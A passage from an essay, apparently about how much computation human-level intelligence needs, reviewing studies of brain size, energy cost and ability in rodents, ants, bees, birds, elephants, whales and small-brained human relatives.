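Mountain rodents seem to show a more lasting reduction in brain size. At high altitude, a small mammal has to burn more energy to stay warm but has less oxygen to burn it with. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues scanned 113 rodent skulls to measure braincase volume (*Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, 2023). After adjusting for skull length, they found smaller braincases in highland than in lowland animals among North American deer mice and African laminate-toothed rats. A third group showed no clear difference, but only 11 of the skulls came from that group.

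The researchers could also separate inheritance from the effects of living at altitude, because some of the deer mouse skulls came from mice born in a laboratory at sea level to parents from 4,350 metres or from 430 metres. The laboratory-born mice with highland parents had the smallest braincases of all, and those with lowland parents had the largest. The difference is therefore largely genetic. Living at altitude seems to enlarge the braincase, possibly because thin air makes the brain swell. It is harder to show that selection for lower energy use caused the genetic difference. Nengovhela and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the habitats as the cause, and birds at high altitude tend to have larger brains than lowland birds.

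A mouse can also save energy without losing any neurons, by temporarily giving up some of the visual precision it has when well fed. Padamsey and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, fed mice less than usual and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons used 29% less ATP on incoming synaptic currents. They fired as often as before because they had also become easier to excite, but their responses were noisier. Each neuron responded to a range of line angles about a third wider than normal, and the mice became worse at telling similar angles apart. Giving hungry mice leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, restored the precision.

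Among insects, the best evidence comes from harvester ants. For *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) removed intact brains from workers of 11 species in one genus and measured how much oxygen the brains used. The brain accounted for 38% of the resting metabolic rate in one small-bodied species and 6% in the largest. By weight, brain tissue used ten times as much energy in the smallest species as in the largest. The species on the more recent branches of the family tree had the brain tissue that used the least energy, which Perl and colleagues take as a sign that selection has favored lower energy use.

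However, the more recent species tend to use more energy on their brains in total. Species whose brain tissue uses less energy for its weight also tend to have bigger workers, so part of the pattern may arise because small ants' tiny brains have to work harder to do the same jobs. Perl and colleagues doubt that size accounts for all of it, because body and brain weight did not follow the family tree the way energy use did. Eleven species is a small sample for telling the two explanations apart.

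The ants also show that brain size can be a poor guide to energy use. The largest brain in the study weighed 0.229 milligrams and used 1.64 microwatts, while another, half as heavy, used 1.76 microwatts. At least when kept alive in a dish at 32 °C, the smaller brain uses about as much energy per gram as a human brain, and the larger one about half as much.

### Cheaper versions of the same brain

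In all of these animals, the brain kept its basic plan while its size or activity changed. This is good evidence that selection can act on the amount of brain tissue and on how active that tissue is. The results don't show that the basic plan uses less energy than any other that would work, and a few suggest that it doesn't.

Researchers bred a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in other insects to form associations quickly, and within ten generations they had lines that did so readily. Neither the fast learners' brains nor any of the brain regions compared were larger than those of ordinary wasps. *What are the costs of learning?* describes a search for other drawbacks, in traits such as lifespan, fat reserves and number of eggs, which found only modest ones. The genes for faster learning were already present in the population, so wasps could evidently have learned faster with the same amount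 of tissue. Fast learning may be a disadvantage in the wild, where a single coincidence can teach a wasp the wrong lesson. If it isn't, selection had left unused an improvement that needed no extra brain tissue and had only modest drawbacks.

Brain tissue in some harvester ant species uses up to ten times as much energy for its weight as in others, yet small and large species all forage for seeds, defend territory and look after the brood. Either the tissue that uses more energy does something better that nobody has measured, or the species that have it could save energy and haven't evolved to. The same two explanations are possible for mammals, whose neurons use more energy than a pigeon's.

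The guppies are better evidence for the argument. Females with smaller brains did worse at the number task, so having less brain tissue did reduce their ability. But the researchers selected only for brain size, not for small-brained fish that could still do the task. Natural selection would favor such fish if they needed the ability and food was scarce. Selecting for both small brains and success at the task would be a much better test of whether a brain can shrink without losing abilities.

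Evolution had plenty of time for large reductions in brain size. Guppy lines came to differ by about 10% in brain size in two or three generations, and 108 successive 10% cuts in neuron number would take a human brain down to about a million neurons, as many as a honeybee has. But each cut would have to leave the animal at least as fit as before, so selection would stop at the first one where the lost ability outweighed the food saved.

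## What insect-sized brains can and cannot do

To judge how far a brain could shrink before losing abilities that matter, we need to know what very small brains can do. In the past decade, bees have passed tests that biologists used to give mainly to apes and birds. The results refute the old idea that a million neurons can support little beyond instinct. They are weaker evidence against the evolutionary-cost argument, because researchers disagree about how the bees solve the tasks and all the tasks are far easier than most of what people do.

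### How many neurons and synapses insects have

The most complete count for an insect comes from the fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed the whole brain of one female from electron microscope images. They counted 139,255 neurons of more than 8,400 types. Software found about 130 million synapses, 54.5 million of which connect two reconstructed neurons. The software makes mistakes, especially about weak connections. Its developers put its accuracy at about 95% for pairs of neurons joined by at least five synapses, according to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, a later analysis of the fly's wiring.

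| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 10,000 |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 | 130 million |
| Honeybee or bumblebee | about 1 million | no full count |

The larger nervous systems in the table also have more synapses per neuron, from about 30 in the worm to 170 in the larva and 900 in the adult fly. At the adult fly's rate, a bee would have a little under a billion synapses, close to the earlier estimate scaled down from humans. So a bee's neurons may each have nearly as many connections as a person's, and the main difference is that the bee has far fewer neurons.

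Some insects have much smaller brains than a fly. *Structure of the Brain of the Smallest Coleoptera* describes a beetle with about 9,500 brain cells, each about 1.25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. The parasitic wasp *Megaphragma* has a brain of nearly the same volume, with a few thousand neurons. Up to 97% of these neurons lose their nucleus, the part of the cell that holds the genes, late in the wasp's development. This frees much space, since cell bodies take up 42% of the beetle's brain. The wasp can still fly, and Polilov (2017) found in *Anatomy of adult Megaphragma* that its body keeps much of the structural complexity of larger insects.

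At least two lineages of these wasps independently lost the nuclei in their brain neurons, according to *Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons*. Evolution can evidently produce very odd designs when an animal has to be tiny. But a neuron without a nucleus can't switch on genes to replace worn-out parts, so this design probably wouldn't suit an animal that has to keep learning for years.

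### Bumblebees that roll balls

Many tests of bee learning resemble foraging, which bees may be specially adapted for. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) used a task unlike foraging. A bee had to roll a ball about its own size to the centre of a platform to get sugar water.

In the main experiment, three yellow balls lay at different distances from the centre, and the researchers glued down the nearer two. Some bees watched a trained bee roll the farthest ball to the centre. Others saw the ball move by itself, pulled by a hidden magnet, and a third group found it already at the centre with the sugar. The researchers then tested each bee alone with all three balls loose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017), bees that had watched another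 bee succeeded in 99% of trials, taking 47 seconds on average. The magnet group succeeded in 78%, taking 84 seconds, and the group with no demonstration succeeded in 34%, taking 96 seconds. Most of the successful bees rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen moving, even though the nearest was now black instead of yellow.

Using the nearest ball saved effort, but it may not have required much insight. A bee that had learned only that a ball should end up in the middle might push whichever ball it met first. The magnet group, which had no other bee's actions to copy, did more than twice as well as the bees with no demonstration, so much of the benefit came from seeing where the ball went. The movement was not entirely new to the bees, since they drag nest material backwards in much the same way, according to Dave Goulson, a bumblebee researcher quoted by Milius (2017) in *Score!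 Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*. The group that watched another bee also included only ten bees.

A 2026 experiment was harder to explain by copying, because nobody showed the bees the solution. The researchers modelled it on a famous test in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. Bumblebees first learned that a blue artificial flower held sugar and that a foam ball was harmless, then had to push the ball off the flower to drink. For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling of a chamber too low to fly in. A bee standing under it couldn't reach it unless it rolled the ball into the right pit and climbed on top. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* reports that 16 of 22 bees did so. A few others hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there, which didn't count as a success.

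Bumblebees like rolling balls, so some might have put the ball in the right place by accident. Olli Loukola, who worked on both experiments, raised this possibility in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026). The researchers therefore put up barriers that hid the flower from the ball's starting position, and about 80% of a new group of bees still succeeded. In another version, described in the data for *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the bees had to choose between two compartments whose contents they couldn't see from the ball, so a bee that moved the ball at random would be right about half the time.

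These controls make accident unlikely, but they don't rule out every simple explanation. The bees had already got sugar by moving a ball near something blue, and bees without experience of the ball failed. Loukola thinks the successful bees had a goal in mind, but he does not credit them with humanlike reasoning, and the study avoids calling the ball a tool, as Prisco reports in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*. The researchers next want to test whether bees can pick an object that will hold them up over one that won't, which would be better evidence that they understand why the ball works.

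Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* may share bees' ability to head for a goal they no longer see. They hunt other spiders and often reach them by long detours that take the prey out of view. Biologists still disagree about whether any spider solves problems by insight.

### A puzzle box with two steps

Bumblebees do much worse when the first step of a task brings no reward. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a red tab turned the lid to uncover sugar water. A bee first had to push away a blue tab that blocked the red one, and it got no reward for that step.

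Three untrained colonies of bees had access to closed two-step boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened one. In two other untrained colonies, 13 bees had opened an easier, one-step box over 12 days. Even with training, bees took about two days to learn the two-step box, and the researchers had to put extra sugar under its blue tab at first and then gradually withdraw it.

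But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box by foraging alongside a trained bee, without any reward for the first step. Some researchers have thought that only humans can learn from others what they could not have worked out alone. Bridges and colleagues propose a simpler explanation than that the bees understood the sequence. All five learners had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, while none of the five bees whose demonstrator made two separate pushes learned to open the box. Squeezing through in effect merged the two steps, so the reward came soon after the first push. A learner following close behind would squeeze through too, and could associate the whole movement with sugar.

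Bumblebees can also learn to pull a string to reach a hidden artificial flower, and the skill can spread through a colony from a single trained bee. Only 2 of almost 300 bees worked it out alone. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (Alem, Perry and colleagues, 2016) likewise explains the spread by simple associations. Whether every step of a task brings a reward seems to matter a great deal for bees, whereas people routinely work for months on steps that bring none.

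### Counting with nine neurons

Honeybees can learn to choose the display with more shapes, or the one with fewer. In Howard (2018), *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, bees chose between displays of one to six shapes, getting sugar water for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. Bees that had learned to choose the smaller number then treated a blank card as smaller still, as if it stood for zero. According to Inverse, when choosing between five shapes and two or three, the "fewer" group was right only about 68% of the time and the "more" group about 75%.

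But a card with more shapes usually also has more total edge length and fine detail, and a blank card has none of either. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained 20 honeybees on the same kind of display and then separated number from the other cues. In one test, the bees chose between three shapes and two shapes that had more edge and detail and were more spread out. About 63% of the time, they followed the other cues over the number they had supposedly learned. MaBouDi and colleagues also simulated a network of nine neurons: seven that responded to fine detail, one that made the decision and one that signalled reward. It reproduced the results on zero without counting.

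Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, argue that the critics' measure of fine detail left out the coarse patterns that bees see best. When they recalculated the measure for a bee's eye, detail no longer explained the bees' choices, and they conclude that bees do process number. This answers one part of the criticism well, but the displays in MaBouDi and colleagues' test also differed in edge length and spread, so correcting one measure doesn't explain why the bees chose against number.

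Even if bees do count, they may need very few neurons for it. A bee flies close to each shape in turn, which makes the problem easier. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) found that four simulated neurons could estimate the number of shapes from what a bee sees on such a flight. Honeybees can also learn to choose by whether two things are the same or different. In *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) reproduced this ability in a model of the bee brain without the control from higher brain regions that many psychologists thought it required.

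These models show that some tasks thought to be advanced need very little computation. They also weaken the case that bees reason, because a bee could pass the test with a method that works for almost nothing else. A real insect would need more neurons than the models contain, though. The nine-neuron network was given its measure of detail as an input, while an insect has to extract it from the light reaching its eyes. In the fruit fly, the two lobes that process vision take up about 41% of the volume in which neurons connect.

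Bees can distinguish only small numbers of objects. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees that saw three dots could pick the matching card of three over a card of four. They could not reliably match four dots when the other card had three, and they failed to tell four from six. *Counting insects* also reports a limit of about four in experiments where bees found food by counting landmarks.

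### Whether large brains mostly repeat themselves

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, used findings like these to argue that brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. Large animals need more and larger nerves to control their bigger muscles. They argue that much of the remaining tissue repeats circuits that a smaller brain already has. Chittka calls this "an endless repetition of the same neural circuits" in Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, and compares large brains to bigger hard drives. The repetition might add detail to a remembered image without adding a new kind of thinking. On this view, how a brain is divided into parts and connected may matter more than its size.

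If Chittka and Niven are right, premise 5 is doubtful, because a large brain might only be doing more of the same simple work. But their evidence shows only that some abilities insects have, such as counting to four or sorting patterns, need few neurons. It doesn't show how many neurons an ability that no insect has would need. Having more copies of a circuit can also make it more useful, because each copy can hold different memories, and an animal that remembers more has more information to reason with.

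Human-level intelligence, as defined here, includes learning across many domains, so greater storage capacity may be a large part of what it requires. By the essay estimate given earlier, the human brain stores about one bit of learned information per thousand synapses. At that rate, a bee with a billion synapses could store roughly a million bits, or about 20,000 words of plain text. Even if every synapse stored one bit, the bee could store only a thousand times as much, which would still be very little compared with what an adult knows. Loukola thinks neuron number is a poor guide to cognitive ability but also suggests that animals that need more long-term memory may need bigger brains.

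### What no insect has been shown to do

No experiment has shown an insect combining signals to express an unlimited range of new messages, as people do with language. The honeybee's dance tells other bees the direction and distance of resources such as food, water or a possible nest site, but as far as anyone knows it conveys little else. Nobody has seen an insect make a tool out of several parts or plan a long sequence of steps. Nor has anyone shown an insect using a principle learned in one domain to invent something in another.

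A colony's achievements don't show what one insect can work out in its lifetime, because a colony has many brains and relies on behaviour that evolved over millions of years. Leafcutter ants farm fungus on the leaves they collect, and many social insects build nests vastly larger than themselves. Social insects do learn some things from nestmates, and this learning plays a part in the honeybee's dance. But Bridges and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed any culture in wild bumblebees of the species they tested. These bees' colonies usually last a single generation, and the young queens that survive have little chance to learn from experienced workers.

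The number of neurons may not explain all of these failures. In one study that Bridges and colleagues cite, bumblebees foraged for an average of just over eight days, and none for more than 22. Insects have far less time to learn than an adult person, and a three-week-old human can't open a puzzle box either, so the insects' failures could partly reflect a shortage of training compute rather than running compute. Bees also lose interest when a task stops yielding a reward, and a bee that gives up looks the same in the results as one that couldn't learn. Researchers have repeatedly underestimated bees, so future studies may again find that they can do more than we now think.

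Even so, bumblebees are very far from human-level intelligence. The two-step box is among the hardest problems they have learned to solve, and none solved it alone. These experiments show that an insect-sized brain can learn flexibly within a narrow range, but not that it would reach human-level intelligence given more time or motivation.

### Smaller neurons and fewer neurons

A brain can shrink by having fewer neurons or smaller ones, and the tiniest beetle's brain has both. A fruit fly has about 15 times as many neurons, each with roughly 45 times as much room for branches and synapses. If the beetle packs its synapses as tightly as the fly does, it has room for only about 20 per neuron, compared with about 900 in the fly. Shrinking neurons this far therefore probably reduces what each one can do.

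Physics also sets a minimum width for axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from neurons. The ion channels in an axon's membrane open and close at random many times a second, and an incoming signal only makes them more likely to open. A channel that opens by chance lets in only a few ions before it closes. Those ions have little effect in an axon of ordinary width, but in a very thin one they can change the voltage enough to open neighbouring channels and set off a false spike, which travels down the axon just as a real one would.

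Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated this process in 2005. According to *Axon size matters*, a summary of their work, false spikes became exponentially more frequent as axons got thinner. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* lists the diameter at which they began to appear as about 0.15 micrometres in a type of mammalian neuron and 0.2 in the squid. The similarity between such different animals suggests that evolution can't avoid the problem by adjusting the details of the axon. In *Faster, Smaller, Better*, Castelvecchi concludes that nature has already made axons nearly as thin as they can be. The limit applies only to neurons that send spikes. Some insect neurons, including the light-sensitive cells in a fly's eye, signal with gradual voltage changes instead.

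Human neurons may still have room to shrink. Fruit flies have 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre of the tissue where neurons connect, while mammalian cortex has less than one. At the fly's density, the human brain's 100 trillion synapses would take up about 13.5 cubic centimetres, a little less than a tablespoon, not counting the long fibres that connect distant regions. That is still thousands of times the volume of a bee's brain, so an insect's head could not hold as many synapses as a human brain has, even at this density.

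The limit set by ion-channel noise therefore helps explain why a tiny brain must have few neurons and synapses, which gives some support to premise 5. It doesn't show how many of them intelligence needs, so it can't settle whether a bee-sized brain, with about a hundred-thousandth of a human brain's synapses, could have human-level intelligence.

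## How ability relates to neuron number in larger animals

A honeybee has a million neurons and a person has 86 billion. Some birds, monkeys, apes, elephants and whales are much cleverer than their brain size would suggest, so they are the best evidence of how far evolution has shrunk a capable brain. How much smaller such a brain seems depends on whether one compares brain mass, brain mass relative to body mass, or the number of neurons in all or part of the brain.

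### Four ways to measure a brain

Brain mass is a poor guide to ability. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet according to Scientific American the cow is no smarter. A bigger body gives the brain more skin to monitor and more muscle to control. In most mammals, neurons also get larger as the brain grows, so their number increases more slowly than brain mass. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

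The encephalization quotient corrects for body size by dividing an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body weight. People have a quotient of about 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. But the African elephant has only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel, and capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than the great apes, which behave more flexibly. The quotient also doesn't suit the evolutionary argument about how much compute intelligence needs, because a computation takes the same number of operations whatever the animal's weight.

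The remaining option is to count neurons. Researchers usually dissolve the brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, mix them evenly, count the nuclei in small samples, and stain some to see what share belong to neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used this method on an African elephant in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014). They had previously proposed that the total number of neurons in the cerebral cortex and cerebellum best predicted ability. The elephant had three times as many neurons as a person, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum.

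| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 0.5 kg | 20–40 billion | about 8 billion |

Only the last column ranks people first. It also fits the claim in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* that elephants are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognizing themselves in a mirror. An article in The Conversation cites elephants and orcas as evidence that an animal can have a large brain without the right circuitry for human-level thought. That may be so, but the elephant's small number of cortical neurons is a simpler explanation. However, researchers came to favour the cortical count partly because the alternatives had ranked the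 wrong animals first, so its success with elephants is not an independent test.

Whales may not be the exception they once seemed to be to the link between ability and neuron number. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, counted cells in sampled slices of tissue, scaled up the result, and concluded that long-finned pilot whales have over 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than people do. But Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dissolved half the brain of one minke whale and estimated that the whole animal had 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier slice count of the same species. They suspect that the slice counts sampled too little tissue, and they expect a pilot whale to have only around 3 billion.

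It is uncomfortable that estimates for one species differ fourfold, and that the recount saved a hypothesis some of its own authors had championed. Still, the recount has persuaded at least one group of opponents. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, had used whales as evidence against neuron counts but withdrew that argument when the new figures appeared.

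If the recount is right, a minke whale has about as many cortical neurons as a macaque or a baboon, though its brain is nearly twice as heavy as ours. The whale has almost 18 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, and the elephant has 45, while other mammals average about four. The researchers suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons handle very low-pitched calls and, in elephants, the trunk. This fits the view that much of a large animal's brain does sensory and motor work.

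Elephants and whales therefore show that a large amount of neural tissue is not enough for human-level intelligence. This doesn't refute the evolutionary-cost argument, whose conclusion is only that a large amount is necessary. But it does make premise 5, that brain size tracks computation, harder to apply, because an elephant's 251 billion cerebellar neurons presumably compute something without making the elephant more intelligent than a person.

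Cortical neuron number is also a noisy predictor of ability. Caspar and colleagues point out that few studies have compared actual neuron counts with test results, and that body mass alone explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron number across mammals and 90% across primates. They estimate that even people have roughly the number expected for a primate of our weight. That is true on their logarithmic scale, where a twofold difference is hard to see. But gorillas weigh more than people and have half as many cortical neurons, so a difference that looks small on that scale could still matter for ability.

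A deeper objection is that there may be no single ability for neuron number to predict. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticizes the habit of treating parts of the brain as onboard computers that differ mainly in capacity. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* suggests that a particular skill may need only a small network, too small to affect the size of the whole brain noticeably. Lemurs, for instance, do as well as larger-brained primates on many tests. This is a good reason not to infer a specific skill from a neuron count, but it matters less for an ability as broad as human-level intelligence, which would presumably need a very large number of such networks.

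### Parrots and crows

Birds are the clearest example of many neurons packed into a small brain. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass, and two to four times as many as rodents. A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016). Most of a bird's neurons are small and connect only to their neighbours, and only a few are large enough to reach distant regions.

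Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cerebral cortex. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, compared crows and rooks with ostriches, which have the largest brains of any bird but are not known for intelligence. The ostrich's forebrain is about three times as heavy, but it has only about 200 million pallial neurons per hemisphere, while the crows and rooks have over 300 million. The difference was larger, about twofold, in the areas that combine information instead of dealing directly with the senses or movement.

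Crows and their relatives make and use tools and do well on planning tests. Like apes and parrots, they are among the animals that will wait longest for a better reward. A simpler test of self-control provides the neatest numerical comparison. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must still go to an end instead of lunging at the food it can now see. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the test to 25 birds and compared their scores with those from an earlier study of 36 species.

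| Species | Correct first attempts | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |

The jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. But the test is too easy to be strong evidence. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, gave it to eight pet cats, which scored 99% with a large glass tube and 74% with a small plastic one. The cats would rank near the top of the table with the large tube but below the macaques with the small one.

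Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They adapted tests designed for apes and children and gave them to eight hand-raised ravens. The tests included following a hidden reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts, picking a tool that would work, and using a person's gaze or pointing to find food. The ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities and on reading the experimenter's intentions. They did slightly worse on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly worse at keeping track of objects in space. They reached this level by four months of age and did not improve over the following year.

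The ravens' scores don't show that they are as intelligent as apes, because these tests are poor at separating species that differ a good deal in other ways. Monkeys also score close to apes, and chimpanzees tie with two-and-a-half-year-old children on the physical tests. Handling also seems to affect scores. Parrots have densely packed forebrains too, but they scored no better than chance in a similar study. Unlike the ravens, they were tested by people who had not raised them.

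Suppose, though, that ravens and orangutans really are about equally able. The orangutan's brain is 26 times as large by volume. In neurons the gap is narrower. An orangutan has about 8 billion in its cortex, while the crows that Ströckens and colleagues examined have over 600 million in the pallium, counting both sides. The ratio is therefore 13 at most, and probably less for ravens, which have bigger brains than crows. (The energy saving may be greater, since a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much glucose as a mammal's.)

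Tighter packing therefore accounts for a factor of at least two in the 26-fold difference in volume, and having fewer neurons accounts for a factor of at most 13. Tighter packing makes a brain lighter without necessarily reducing how much it computes, so only the smaller number of neurons is evidence that an ape's abilities need less computation than an ape's brain performs.

Birds can also support the argument that evolution would have used fewer neurons if fewer were enough. Extra weight makes flying harder, so birds have had more reason than most animals to evolve small, capable brains. Yet the cleverest birds have hundreds of millions of neurons in the forebrain. They evolved these separately from primates, since the ancestors of birds and mammals split about 300 million years ago. If a few million neurons were enough for the same abilities, we might expect some equally clever bird to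 have only that many. This doesn't prove that the neurons make crows clever. In Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*, Erich Jarvis, a neurobiologist who studies vocal learning in birds, says that researchers still have to demonstrate the link.

### Small-brained human relatives

Crows and apes are far from human-level intelligence. Extinct human relatives were closer, and at least two species with very small brains survived until late in human evolution.

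*Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026, *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*). That is between a third and just under half the volume of ours, and within the range of gorillas. Yet the fossils are only 241,000 to 335,000 years old. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had an even smaller brain, usually estimated at about 420 millilitres, and excavators found simple stone tools in the same cave as its bones.

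Nobody has found a clear set of stone tools with *Homo naledi*, but the thickened bone in its fingers suggests it regularly made and used them. Casts of the inside of its skull show a frontal lobe folded much like a modern person's, including a region we use for speech and toolmaking. Cofran and colleagues take this as support for the old idea that a brain can be reorganized without growing. They add that the shape of a skull also depends on the eye sockets and face, so a bulge they measured may not reflect an enlarged brain region.

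The boldest claim about *Homo naledi* is that it buried its dead. The remains lie about 30 metres underground in South Africa's Rising Star Cave, beyond at least 80 metres of cramped passages. Berger, Makhubela and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* that some bodies lay in pits dug for them. These would be the earliest known burials by a wide margin, but other archaeologists have disputed the evidence.

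The archaeologist Paul Pettitt has proposed three questions to settle whether the bones got there through funerary behaviour: whether the chamber had another entrance, whether anyone carried a light, and whether whole bodies or only parts went in. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* reports that repeated searches have found no easier way in. The excavators have reported hearths, charcoal and soot, but they have not published dates for them, so a later visitor could have lit the fires. It is plausible that *Homo naledi* took its dead into the cave, but whether it dug graves for them remains unresolved.

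Even a confirmed burial would be weak evidence of how much brain human-level intelligence needs, because many animals respond to their dead in some way. Cofran and colleagues also call it premature to credit *Homo naledi* with the more advanced tools found elsewhere in Africa from the same period. The safest reading is that a brain about a third the size of ours could support some toolmaking, and possibly some planning and cooperation in the dark. There is no sign that either species could have learned and invented as widely as people do.

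### Differences among people

People vary considerably in brain size. Among 29 skulls of *Homo sapiens* from the Upper Paleolithic, the largest had 38% more room for a brain than the smallest, going by the figures in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The number of cortical neurons varies even more. In each of three studies summarized in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the person with the most had about twice as many as the person with the fewest. Some of that spread must be counting error, and because the counts require dissection, they can't easily show what a living person with few neurons can do.

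Researchers can roughly estimate a person's neuron number from the brain anatomy shown in scans. According to Caspar and colleagues, studies that do this find a moderate link between neuron number and test scores, and the strength of the link differs markedly between men and women. Evidence from other species is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on some tests, and *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that larger-brained dog breeds are better at holding back an action, but laboratory mice with more neurons show no advantage.

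How efficiently brain areas are connected also seems to matter. In one study that Scientific American describes, people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs, and in another, of 29 people, those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory. Extra tissue probably helps a little, as premise 2 would suggest for tissue that selection has kept, but a well-connected brain can evidently outperform a somewhat larger one.

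Human brains may have shrunk recently. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the past 10,000 years, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes it as more than smaller bodies can explain. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* links the decline to the earlier adoption of symbolic thought. If that is right, a new way of thinking might have let a smaller brain do as much or more.

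The decline in brain size is disputed, however. In 2021 DeSilva and colleagues dated it to about 3,000 years ago, but in 2022 Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed their data and found no decline over that period. If brains did shrink by a tenth, each person needed around 50 kcal less a day. Provided that people lost no ability along with the tissue, this would have helped them in a famine and would be a good example of selection shrinking an organ that uses a lot of energy, but nobody can check whether they lost any.

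### How large the savings are

The largest reduction in neurons for roughly equal performance is from orangutans to crows, at most 13-fold. Brain volume is about threefold smaller in *Homo floresiensis* than in modern people, and that reduction probably came with a loss of ability. If we make the very generous assumption that neither reduction lowered ability and that a human brain could combine them, it would need about a fortieth of its present neurons, or 2.2 billion. That is still 2,200 times as many as a honeybee has.

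## Why evolution might have missed a small intelligent brain

Even if a million neurons, wired in the right way, could support human-level intelligence, insects might not have evolved such a brain. It may not have helped an insect leave more offspring, in which case premise 3 is false. Or it may have helped a great deal, but no series of small improvements led to it, in which case premise 4 is false. Either explanation could apply to insects, but human ancestors differ because they already benefited from being intelligent.

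### The wait before intelligence pays

A young animal with a large brain has to supply it with energy long before the brain is much use for finding food. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), van Schaik, Song and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem. Brains work poorly without practice, and many mammals master skills such as tool use only long after weaning. Young animals are also small, inexperienced and low in rank, so they are more likely to die. A young mammal's brain, including a child's, uses a larger share of the body's energy than an adult's does, and the play it needs to develop properly takes energy too. Without help, the animal would probably need more energy than it could find until it was nearly grown.

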